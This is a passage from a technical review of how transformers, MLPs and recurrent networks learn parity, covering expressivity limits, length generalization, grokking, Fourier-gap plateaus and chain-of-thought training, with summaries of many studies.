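and the head returns v₀ + ρ(t)·(v₁ − v₀). This is a point on the straight segment from v₀ to v₁. As t goes from 0 to n, the point moves from one end to the other in n steps. This is the count line from the start of this reference, with uneven spacing unless Γ = 1.

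The readout subtracts the score for "even" from the score for "odd". Along the segment, this difference is a continuous line made of straight pieces. The line can bend only where a hidden unit switches on or off, and each of the h units switches at most once along a straight segment, so the line has at most h bends.

For parity, the difference must change sign each time the count rises by one, so it crosses zero n times as the count goes from 0 to n. The difference is not zero at the count between two neighbouring crossings. A straight piece that is zero at both ends is zero everywhere, so the line must bend somewhere between the two crossings. There are n − 1 gaps between crossings, so h must be at least n − 1, and the model fails once n exceeds h + 1.

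When h = 8, the eight units can produce the eight bends that nine-bit strings need. Ten-bit strings have eleven possible counts, so the line has to cross zero ten times and bend in each of the nine gaps between crossings, which eight units can't do with any weights.

A model too narrow to compute parity exactly can still answer most strings correctly. With eight bends, the line can cross zero nine times, which is enough to get counts 0 to 9 right and miss only the string of ten ones, for 1,023 correct answers out of 1,024. Even at 100 bits, the model could place its nine crossings among the ten counts from 46 to 55, where most random strings fall, and answer about 82 percent of strings correctly. If a model of this kind scores 50 percent at that length, the width limit is not the only cause.

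Zhu and Chiang compare parity with easier tasks by their exact-solution volume, the fraction of a bounded box of parameters that gives the right answer on every string of length n. They trained models with h = 8 on the easier tasks, at lengths up to 51, and tested them at ten times that length.

| Task | Exact-solution volume as n grows | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | Constant | 100% |
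| Majority | Proportional to 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Look up the bit at a given position | Proportional to 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| The same lookup with modified attention | Proportional to 1/n | 85.1% |
| Parity | 0 once n > h + 1 | Not trained |

They conclude that length generalization gets harder the faster this volume shrinks. The lookup task supports this best, because they used the volume calculation to find the attention term that caused the trouble, and limiting that term improved volume and accuracy. One result counts against this conclusion. When they added sinusoidal position codes, the volume for majority shrank much faster, but accuracy was 87.5 percent.

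The first bit has constant volume in Zhu and Chiang's model but zero volume in Kövér and colleagues' theorem, because Zhu and Chiang scale the attention scores by log n and use position codes that grow with position. This lets a head keep selecting the first bit at any length. Zero volume for parity also means different things in the two studies. In Zhu and Chiang's model, no solution exists on long strings when h is fixed, so their result doesn't measure how hard it would be to find one in a wider or deeper model.

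### Strings longer than those in training

Experiments had shown the problem before these theories explained it. Several studies cited by Hahn and Rofin, including *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* by Delétang and colleagues, found that transformers' solutions for short strings did not work on longer ones. Recurrent networks learned parity easily and generalized to longer strings. Anil and colleagues found in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) that transformers handle parity well if they write out intermediate steps.

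Hahn and Rofin's theorem explains why even a nearly perfect model has trouble with longer strings. Suppose training ends very close to parameters that compute parity at every length. The small remaining difference may do no harm at the training length, but on long enough strings it has the same effect as the random parameter changes in the theorem.

More training does not reliably help. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on parity for strings of up to 16 bits and tested 50 checkpoints from the run. On new strings of the training lengths, loss fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the model did not improve steadily. Checkpoints with a higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate one had one of the highest losses.

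A more accurate model can have a higher loss because the usual loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that is right half the time, with 60 percent confidence in each answer, has an average loss of 0.71, while one that is right 70 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence, has a loss of 0.93. Someone who picks a checkpoint by its loss on long strings may therefore discard the most accurate one.

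Feeding the model's own state back into it helps much more. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, split eight layers into an encoder, which processes all bits in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them in order. At each bit, the decoder also receives its own final output from the previous bit. They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on 256-bit strings, with three random seeds. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50.07 percent. Models with two of the five layer splits scored 100 percent with every seed, and one of these splits used a single decoder layer.

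Zhang and colleagues also trained the model without the feedback. Accuracy was near chance from 64 bits onward for every split, so the gain depended on the feedback and not on the other changes to the architecture. Updating the feedback only once every four bits still gave 99 percent accuracy at 64 bits. Feedback slows training because the decoder can't process the bits of a string in parallel. In one timing test, a version without feedback trained more than four times as fast.

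With feedback, a network can learn a recurrent solution that keeps the parity so far and combines it with the next bit. This step is an XOR, which has an average sensitivity of 2 however long the string is. Parity over the full string still has sensitivity n, but the model computes it by repeating this step. The sharpness theorem does not apply to this solution because the theorem assumes a fixed number of layers.

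A looped transformer repeats its layers over the whole string instead of passing a state from bit to bit. In the parity experiments of *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a single shared layer runs n times on a string of n bits, and training never supplies the parity of just part of the string. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) used only six loops for strings of 1 to 40 bits. Most versions came close to perfect accuracy within that range, and their predictions stayed uncertain for more loops on longer strings. Six loops are enough to compute the parity of up to 64 bits with a tree that combines neighbouring blocks in pairs, but these results don't show whether the models built one.

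Repeating the same step doesn't guarantee success at every length. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested transformers on a related task, tracking items as they swap places. On 11 to 19 swaps, more than it had seen in training, a recurrent transformer got the whole arrangement right 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for a transformer with seven separate layers. On 20 to 40 swaps, the recurrent transformer's accuracy fell to 4.6 percent, and beyond 40 it did no better than the other transformer. Errors in a repeated step can build up, so the step has to be nearly exact.

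There may be no general fix. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee length generalization for transformers in general. It also notes that experiments have achieved only partial success, such as generalizing from 40 to 500 symbols, and that larger models and more data do not necessarily help.

### Does failure on longer strings mean that no rule was learned?

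A model can follow an exact rule over a limited range of lengths. With eight hidden units, Zhu and Chiang's one-layer model can represent the odd-even pattern on strings of nine bits but must fail on at least one string of ten. If such a model fails on longer strings, it has no rule that works for every length, but it may still compute parity from the count of 1s within its range.

New strings of the training length are a better test of that narrower ability. There are more than a billion 30-bit strings, and similarity to known strings doesn't help a model predict parity. A small model that is right on nearly all of them must be doing something more general than recalling individual cases, even if it fails at 31 bits.

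*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. The theorem excludes partial rules only if some transformer of that kind computes the target function at all lengths and the learner matches it on every string up to the required length. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits alone, and a test on a random sample can miss the few on which the two differ.

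A model with accuracy near 50 percent may also have learned parity over part of the string. Suppose a model trained on 40-bit strings is given 256-bit strings, and it computes the parity of the first 40 bits perfectly but ignores the other 216. It will be right on exactly half of all possible strings, the same accuracy expected from guessing. So will a model that computes the parity of 255 bits and ignores only one. Researchers can distinguish these cases by flipping one bit at a time and recording which flips change the answer, or by comparing the answers with the parity of different parts of the string. The first model's answer would change with every flip in the first 40 positions and with none after them.

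## What changes inside a network while it learns

Sparse parity, like full parity, is hard to learn gradually, because a model that misses a single relevant bit does no better than guessing. Networks still learn it when k, the number of relevant bits, is small, and researchers have tracked them through training to find out how.

### Progress during the plateau

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and several less common networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. An MLP is a feed-forward network without attention that takes all the bits at once. Every training step used new random strings, so the networks had no fixed set of examples to memorize. In almost all architectures, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped quickly.

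There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, and each labelled string rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a dozen or so strings are nearly enough to identify the right three. Gradient descent takes far longer because it learns from averages over many strings, and the label is uncorrelated with the parity of any wrong set of bits.

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that training during the long plateau is a blind search, wandering until it happens on the right bits. Blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but in a million random trials no network succeeded near the start. Networks with the same starting weights learned at about the same time even when they were trained on different strings. Widening the networks also brought diminishing returns, whereas running more blind searches in parallel would keep shortening the wait.

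### The Fourier gap

They propose instead that the gradient already distinguishes relevant bits from irrelevant ones at the start of training. For example, suppose the bits are written as +1 and −1, n is 5, and the label y is the product of the first two bits, so k is 2. Suppose also that we take a single ReLU neuron with all five weights equal to 1 and train its output to agree with the label by maximizing the average of y times the output.

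The neuron is active only when the sum of the bits is positive, which happens on 16 of the 32 strings. The push on weight i is y·xᵢ on those strings and zero on the rest.

- For the first bit, y·x₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂. This is +1 on 11 of the 16 active strings and −1 on 5, so the average over all 32 strings is 6/32, or 3/16. The second bit gives the same result.
- For the third bit, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. This is +1 on 7 of the active strings and −1 on 9, so the average is −2/32, or −1/16. The fourth and fifth bits give the same result.

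The first update therefore raises both relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three. A single ReLU neuron of this kind can't compute the XOR of the two bits, but its gradient shows which two bits matter.

The averages in this example are Fourier coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a function f on a set of bits, written f̂, is the average of f times the product of those bits. Here f is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If S is the set of relevant bits, the push on a relevant weight is the coefficient on S with that bit removed, and the push on an irrelevant weight is the coefficient on S with that bit added. The function has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

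|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ that leaves out one bit of S and every set S⁺ that adds one bit to it. In the example, the gap is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8.

For a neuron whose weights are all 1, the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2) as the string length n grows, so finding the relevant bits takes roughly n^(k−1) strings. That number is manageable when k is 2 or 3. If half of the bits are relevant, the gap is exponentially small, because there are exponentially many sets of that size, all with equal coefficients, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to less than 1.

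Barak and colleagues prove that the gap is enough to train an MLP when k is even, n is odd, the starting weights are all +1 or −1, and each batch contains on the order of nᵏ strings. With batches that large, the relevant bits stand out after one step. Their networks also learned with small batches and other random starting weights, which the proof does not cover.

### Why the error stays flat while the weights move

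To explain the plateau itself, Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions together. Each function receives its own group of bits, with exactly one relevant bit in each group. Suppose there are three groups of 100 bits, and all the weights start at 1. Averaged over all strings, the gradient is zero for the irrelevant weights, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three relevant weights stay equal, so each grows at the rate w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. The error follows from the weights:

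| Time t | Relevant weights | Irrelevant weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0% |

By t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but the error has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. Each linear function now matches the sign of its relevant bit on about 58 percent of strings. The product of the three has the right sign on only 50.2 percent, because small advantages nearly vanish when they are multiplied. Each relevant weight also grows faster as the others get larger. Together these two effects produce a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error, without any sudden change in how the network learns.

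In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily through the plateau. It behaved differently when they trained on random labels, so it did not depend only on how long the network had trained.

Transformers can divide the search for the relevant bits among their attention heads. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) trained two-layer transformers on parity with six relevant bits and found that models with more heads learned faster. Attention to the relevant bits rose at the same time as accuracy, so the attention pattern in these models was of little use for predicting the jump in accuracy.

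### A few neurons take over

A small, fixed training set produces a different kind of plateau. The network soon fits its training examples, but its accuracy on new strings stays near chance until a much later jump, called grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking in an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, where three of the bits determine the label.

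Merrill and colleagues counted the neurons a network needed by removing neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as its predictions stayed the same. The number needed fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, ending at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in five runs. Until shortly before the jump, the weights of these neurons were about as large on average as those of the rest. They then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights shrank. After the jump, the few large neurons reproduced the whole network's predictions, and the others no longer did. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalizes.

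The final sizes of the sparse subnetwork are indirect evidence of how it computes parity. A network can match patterns with eight neurons, one for each possible pattern of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also give a version with six. Counting would need only four, three to fold the count line back on itself and one to supply a constant. No run ended with four neurons, so Merrill and colleagues suggest that the networks match patterns. However, a network could also count with six or eight neurons if some duplicated others.

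The earlier, dense stage may involve more than memorization. Merrill and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number. Before the jump, its accuracy on new pairs matched the share of pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, so it had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before it learned to add.

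### Representation and readout

Barak and colleagues found gradual progress in networks trained on new strings at every step. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for gradual progress during grokking. They call each network's final linear map the readout and treat everything before it as producing a representation. For sparse parity with n = 40 and k = 3, they trained an MLP on 1,200 strings and a one-block transformer on 1,000. They also studied modular addition and the composition of permutations.

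To measure the representation, they projected the activations onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier could still separate the classes at least half of the time. For parity, the classes are odd and even strings. A lower number means the separation is more robust.

This number fell throughout training, which suggests that the representation began to improve before the jump. Across all the tasks and architectures, roughly 20 to 80 percent of the total decrease on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise, compared with 5 to 50 percent on test examples. The gradual account therefore fits some cases much better than others. In a case at 5 percent, nearly all of the improvement on test examples came during or after the jump.

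Chou and colleagues also measured how closely the similarities between activations matched the labels, which indicates how fast a new readout would learn from those activations. Before the jump, the match was closer on training examples than on test examples. This gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data, and it shrank towards zero as grokking finished. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, which used 5,000 strings for sparse parity.

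They conclude that the readout settles on the training data before the representation can support generalization. But the measure uses only activations and labels, not the readout's weights. It shows which examples would drive the readout's learning, so they infer the readout's bias rather than measure it directly.

A late jump in test accuracy does not always come from slow improvement in the representation. In a known example with handwritten digits, Chou and colleagues found that the representation got worse before test accuracy rose. The example relied on unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 training images, and the delay disappeared under more ordinary settings.

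### Transformers and MLPs on noisy parity

The same task can favour different architectures depending on the amount of data and noise. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a three-block transformer with a three-layer MLP on noisy k-parity, in which a set share of the labels is wrong. Half of the d input bits were relevant, far more than in the experiments above.

Without noise, both models reliably learned 16-bit inputs from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. With ten times as many examples, the MLP could handle 22 bits. The transformer got worse. These are its results on 18-bit inputs after at most 10,000 training steps:

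| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| New strings at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorized the training set. With 80,000, it couldn't even fit the training set in the time available.

With more examples, the model saw each one fewer times, so Paren repeated the experiment, increasing the number of training steps in proportion to the amount of data. The transformer then learned parity on up to 20 bits with 240,000 examples. At 22 bits, the extra data slowed the fitting. Training accuracy was 77.1 percent with 240,000 examples and 90.4 percent with 24,000, even though the model trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set. Test accuracy was still higher with the larger set, at 70.2 percent against 59.7 percent.

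Transformers did better with noisy labels than MLPs, which often memorized the wrong labels. The transformers tended to learn the underlying parity instead. Paren attributes this to the transformers' stronger bias toward simple functions, which agrees with an earlier study by Peters and colleagues.

The same preference becomes a disadvantage when the data contain a shortcut. In one experiment, each input contained five easy parities that each matched the label 60 percent of the time and a sixth that always matched. A majority vote over the five easy ones would be right about 68 percent of the time if their errors were independent, so a model can beat chance without learning the sixth. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer had trouble using the sixth parity once it had 10 or more bits, or 14 when the easy ones had only two bits each. With new strings at every step, the MLP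 improved in every setting. The transformer often did worse, and it failed to learn the sixth parity when it was complex.

Paren found that MLPs needed fewer parameters and less computation, although theory might suggest that attention has the advantage. Paren reports that Han and Ghoshdastidar proved in 2025 that a single attention head can efficiently identify the relevant bits in cases where an MLP with a similar number of parameters can't. Such a head could average only the relevant bits, as in Lintilhac and Shaikh's construction. The findings may not conflict, because the theorem describes how requirements grow with size, while the experiments used small models.

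Why varied data slow the transformer down remains unexplained. Paren suggests that attention finds the relevant bits quickly only if their signal stands out from the noise in the gradient, and that more varied data weaken this signal. Measuring the gradient or the Fourier gap during training could test this idea, but Paren did not do this. Architecture may also not fully explain the difference between the transformer and the MLP. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two models had different learning rates and regularization.

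### From a tree of states to a finite automaton

In running parity, every bit matters, so the network has to learn a step it can repeat rather than find a relevant subset of bits. To study how this happens, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on every string of up to 10 bits. The network's only record of the string so far is its stored state, a vector of hidden activations. When training succeeded, the network also gave correct answers on strings of 10,000 bits, the longest they tested.

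At each stage of training, van Rossem and Saxe extracted a finite automaton from the network. Every string leads to a hidden vector, and they counted two vectors as one state if they were almost identical. If the strings 11 and 00 lead to exactly the same vector, the network must produce the same outputs for both whenever the same bits follow.

At first, the small random starting weights gave the network only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, which fits the training data but contains no rule for longer strings. As the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and the loss fell simultaneously for all tested string lengths.

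The training data doesn't reward correct answers on longer strings, so van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings require the same answers whatever symbols follow, but the network gets them right only for the first. Moving the second string's hidden vector towards the first's also moves the outputs for that string towards the correct ones, so gradient descent may pull the two vectors together.

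They modelled this for a pair of nearby vectors that gradient descent can move freely. At the end of training, the squared distance between the two is

D² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two strings, averaged over the continuations they share, and is zero if they always agree. A is the squared distance at the start minus a term that grows with the number of shared continuations N, and with how strongly the outputs initially change with distance. The vectors merge, so that D = 0, when

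B = 0 and A < 0.

For example, with A = −4 and B = 0, D² is −2 + 2 = 0, so the vectors merge. With A = −4 and B = 1.5, D² is −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, and the vectors stay apart. In running parity, the strings 11 and 00 can merge because adding the same bits to either one always gives the same answer, but 1 and 0 can't. In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output.

If each recurrent step initially shrinks distances by an average factor G < 1, the condition A < 0 becomes roughly

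C < N · G^(n−m).

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of their shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m. If G is 1/2 and N stays the same, increasing m from 4 to 8 makes the right-hand side 16 times larger. Short strings are therefore the least likely to merge, and merging requires enough data and small enough starting weights. When Van Rossem and Saxe varied both, all the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from 50 to 100 percent at a sharp boundary.

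The finished automaton had far more than two states. Some pairs of sequences were too short to merge, and others may never have come close enough during training. Van Rossem and Saxe applied Hopcroft's algorithm, which combines states that no future input can distinguish, and it reduced the automaton to the two-state machine for parity. A network can therefore compute the exact rule even if its activations don't form one cluster for "even" and one for "odd".

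The basic model explains the merging but not the tree that comes first. A second version gives the two vectors different learning speeds, so they can drift apart before they merge. Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar drifting in the trained network, more often in pairs whose learning speeds differed more. They also got similar results on tasks defined by random automata. The model leaves out noise, regularization and interactions among more than two vectors.

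This account fits transformers less well, because a transformer can attend to every earlier position instead of relying on one hidden vector. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and counted states in both the attention matrix and the hidden activations. In the attention matrix, the states first split and then merged, much as in the recurrent network. The hidden activations showed no clear merging, so someone who looked only at them would have missed this pattern. The experiment didn't involve parity, and van Rossem and Saxe say it is unclear how such merging would give a transformer an algorithm.

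### Falling rank follows grokking

Several studies of grokking have found that the weight matrices become simpler around the time test accuracy jumps. This simplification could cause the network to generalize, or it could be a consequence. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) investigates this question in a one-layer transformer and an MLP trained on modular arithmetic, a task for which networks often arrange numbers in circles. The paper measures simplicity by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. A matrix with k equal, nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of k.

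All 29 transformer runs that grokked had memorized their training data within 250 steps, but test accuracy did not reach 95 percent, defined as the onset, until somewhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the feed-forward block's input matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, however late the onset was. The drop began before the onset, but in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already passed 10 percent by the time the drop began. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60 percent in the grokked runs and by 15 to 23 percent in seven runs that memorized without grokking.

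The number of directions a network appears to need depends on how researchers count them. In the MLP, the number needed to keep 99 percent of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 after the onset, but the number needed to keep the outputs nearly unchanged stayed at about 122. The correct answers had gained a larger lead over the wrong ones, so Mehendale and Chopra could delete more of the matrix before answers changed. Merrill and colleagues also counted neurons by whether predictions changed, so a larger lead could explain part of the drop they found.

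Timing alone can't rule out a causal role, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced matrices to have low rank from the start. They wrote a matrix W as a product AB and limited the number of columns in A. Because this changes training even without a limit, they used a product of full rank as the control. These are the results for the transformer's feed-forward input matrix, with five runs per row:

| Form of the matrix | Maximum rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) |
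|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 128 | 5 | 10,500 |
| Product (control) | 128 | 5 | 14,100 |
| Product | 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Product | 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Product | 16 | 3 | 16,417 |
| Product | 8 | 1 | 12,500 |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of this matrix, so rank limits of 16 or more still allowed it. If low rank caused grokking, these limits should have made it start earlier, but it started at the same time or later. Limiting the rank of the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The other five grokked somewhat earlier than the control on average, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because most runs failed.

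In the MLP, writing the first matrix as a product, without limiting the rank, brought the onset of grokking forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667. With the rank limited to 64, the onset came at step 2,450, almost 50% later than in this control. Without the control, low rank would seem to make grokking five times faster.

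## Models taught the intermediate steps

When a model is trained only on the final answers to a k-parity problem, its loss barely falls if it finds only some of the relevant bits. Training it on partial parities as well removes this obstacle. The model learns to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate results that ends with the answer, and each new result takes only one XOR.

### One hard problem becomes many easy ones

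Suppose n is 8 and the relevant bits are the first, third, sixth and eighth. These four bits can be the leaves of a tree, with one node above them holding the XOR of bits 1 and 3 and another holding the XOR of bits 6 and 8. The root holds the XOR of these two nodes, which is the answer. On the string 10010101, the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The lower nodes are 1⊕0 = 1 and 1⊕1 = 0, and the root is 1⊕0 = 1. The training data list these results after the string, so 1, 0 and 1 fill positions 9, 10 and 11.

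The steps can also form a chain that adds one relevant bit at a time. On the same string, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1.

Either way, the number of inputs to a step doesn't grow with k. If n is 30 and k is 16, there are about 145 million possible sets of relevant bits. The tree has only 15 nodes above the leaves, and each has fewer than 1,000 possible pairs of inputs. Barak and colleagues estimate that finding the relevant bits takes roughly n^(k−1) strings, which is about n when k is 2.

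### Learning which positions to read

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole tree in one gradient update. They use teacher forcing, where the model sees the correct values of all earlier nodes during training instead of its own predictions. At test time it has to generate the nodes itself.

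When bits are written as +1 and −1, XOR is multiplication. To compute a node, the model uses attention to take a weighted average of earlier values, then applies a function φ, where φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. Since φ is fixed, the model only has to learn which earlier values to attend to. If it splits its attention equally between the node's two inputs, the average is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so φ returns their product.

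Attention starts out uniform. For node 9 in the example, the gradient contains averages of products such as x₉x₁x₃ over the training strings. Since x₉ = x₁x₃, this product is 1 on every string. The product x₉x₁x₆ equals x₃x₆, which averages nearly zero. With somewhat more than n² training strings, the gradient terms for the two correct inputs are clearly larger than the noise, and one large update moves nearly all the attention to those inputs. Teacher forcing lets this happen at every node at once.

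The proof covers a heavily simplified model in which attention depends only on position, there is no residual connection, and φ computes XOR from the start. The proof explains how training finds the inputs to each step, but not how a feed-forward block learns XOR.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for the chain, with a feed-forward block that does learn the XOR. Suppose the model has written b₁⊕b₃ and must write b₁⊕b₃⊕b₆ next. If the last result was 0, the next one equals b₆, and if it was 1, the next one is the opposite of b₆. Given the last result, b₆ therefore determines the next one, and no other single bit provides any information about it. When the model is trained only on the final answer, no single bit is correlated with the label.

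The proof divides training into three phases. First, the feed-forward weights become correlated with the relevant bit at each step. This correlation then causes attention to move to that bit. Finally, the feed-forward block learns to combine that bit with the previous step's result. By the end of training, each step's attention is within 1/n⁸ of being entirely on a single position.

With the intermediate steps, the number of training strings required is nearly proportional to n. Without them, the number is exponential in k, even though a one-layer model of the same size can represent the answer. This lower bound assumes that the model makes a fixed number of passes through the data and has too little memory to store about nk bits, so the bound doesn't apply to much larger models. The result for training with the steps also depends on simplifications, including fixed random embeddings, no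 layer normalization and specially chosen starting weights. In both results, k is smaller than n only by a factor that is a power of log n.

Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 30-bit strings. The number of examples it needed to reach perfect validation accuracy grew exponentially with k when it was trained only on answers, but linearly when the training included the intermediate steps. For k = 3, attention became sparse, concentrating on a few positions, at the same time as accuracy jumped, both with and without the steps.

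### What the feedback has to tell the model

Without teacher forcing, a mistake at one node corrupts every node above it. Kim and Suzuki address this by checking each level of the tree. An untrained node returns nearly −1 on every string, because uniform attention gives an average near 0 and φ(0) = −1. They therefore run the model on additional unlabeled random strings, and if a node's outputs are nearly all −1, they set the next level's outputs to zero to keep meaningless values out of later steps. With this check and weights rounded to whole numbers after each update, the model provably learns the tree one level at a time, in log₂ k updates.

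They tested these ideas on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits, using smaller learning rates and no rounding. The model trained only on final answers stalled almost immediately, with outputs near zero. A model that had labels for every step but relied on its own earlier results got better at the intermediate steps, then became unstable and never predicted the final answer better than chance. The model trained with teacher forcing solved the problem, as did the one with the check, whose loss fell in separate stages as it learned each level.

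Feedback can also come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own steps and receives a reward. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) compares this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on steps written in advance. The paper analyses parity, AND and OR of k relevant bits.

| Training method | What the model learns from | Result |
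|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with teacher forcing | Correct next step after correct earlier steps | Learns all steps together |
| Reinforcement, with a reward for each step | A check on every step it writes | Learns all steps together |
| Supervised, without teacher forcing | Correct next step after its own earlier steps | Learns one step after another |
| Reinforcement, with a reward for the answer only | Whether the final answer is right | Hard for parity |

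The original difficulty returns in the last case. A chain that reads one wrong bit gives the right answer no more often than a chain that reads only irrelevant bits, so a nearly correct procedure earns no more reward on average than a useless one. Learning depends on each step getting informative feedback, which both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can provide. The analysis leaves multi-layer transformers and finite training sets to future work.

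### The iteration head

The proofs by Kim and Suzuki and by Wen and colleagues tie each step to a fixed position in the string. To compute running parity on strings of varying length, the model has to locate the next bit to process. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) describe a way to do this with two layers and one attention head per layer, and they found it in trained models.

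The model receives the input bits and an end-of-input mark, then writes the running parities one by one. To write the third result for 1011, it needs the third input bit, 1, and its own second result, also 1. It proceeds as follows:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input mark and copies its position.
2. The first feed-forward block subtracts that position from the current one, which shows how many results the model has written and therefore which bit it needs next.
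3. The head in the second layer attends to that bit and copies it.
4. The second feed-forward block combines the bit with the last result, which the residual stream has carried along, and gets 1⊕1 = 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call the attention part of this circuit an iteration head. They trained the model on strings of up to 32 bits, and its attention maps on 29-bit strings matched the description. After the end of the input, the first head always attended to the mark, while the second moved along the input one bit at a time. These patterns hardly changed with the values of the bits. Accuracy rose in steps, and the model learned short strings first.

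Cabannes and colleagues tested the division of labour more directly with a transfer experiment. They first trained a model to copy its input, a task that needs the next bit but not the previous result. They then retrained only the second feed-forward block on parity, and the model reached 100 percent accuracy. The attention layers learned for copying were therefore good enough for parity, and the retrained block could compute the XOR. Attention maps alone would not have shown this. They also saw variations on the circuit, especially when the embeddings had too few dimensions to keep all the information separate.

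This model writes out the partial parities as text, so its layers can compute one XOR at a time instead of the whole string's parity at once.

### Moving the steps into the layers

Because writing out the steps makes the model slower, Deng and colleagues proposed removing them gradually during training so that the model learns to do the computation internally. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the parity tree, removing a whole level at a time. This takes log₂ k stages, compared with k − 1 when removing one result at a time.

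Their experiment used a four-layer transformer on 30-bit strings with 16 relevant bits. The 15 nodes above the leaves occupy positions 31 to 45. Zeros replace the removed results, so the positions remain available as working space.

| Stage | Results replaced by zeros | Layer trained in this stage | What that layer computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | First | Parities of 8 pairs of bits |
| 2 | 8 | Second | Parities of 4 groups of four |
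| 3 | 12 | Third | Parities of 2 groups of eight |
| 4 | 14 | Fourth | Parity of all 16 bits |

Each stage lasted 500 updates. The loss jumped whenever a level disappeared from the input, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. After the fourth stage, the input contained only the original 30 bits and zeros, and the model answered every validation string correctly in one pass. In each layer, every node at the corresponding level of the tree attended almost entirely to its two children. The first layer read pairs of input bits, the second read pairs of results from the first, and so on up to the root.

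Huang and colleagues also prove that this training works with log₂ k layers when k grows in proportion to n. Each stage takes one gradient update on somewhat more than n² strings. Once a layer computes the right values, φ is almost flat at the averages it receives, so later updates change that layer's weights only slightly. Rounding the weights to whole numbers removes these changes.

Much of this order comes from the design. Only the attention weights are trainable, and the function φ again supplies the XOR. A mask hides all nodes at the same level or above, and fixed gates let each layer write only at the positions for its own level. An untrained layer with uniform attention returns nearly −1 everywhere, and without the gates these values would drown out the signal the next layer needs to tell positions apart.

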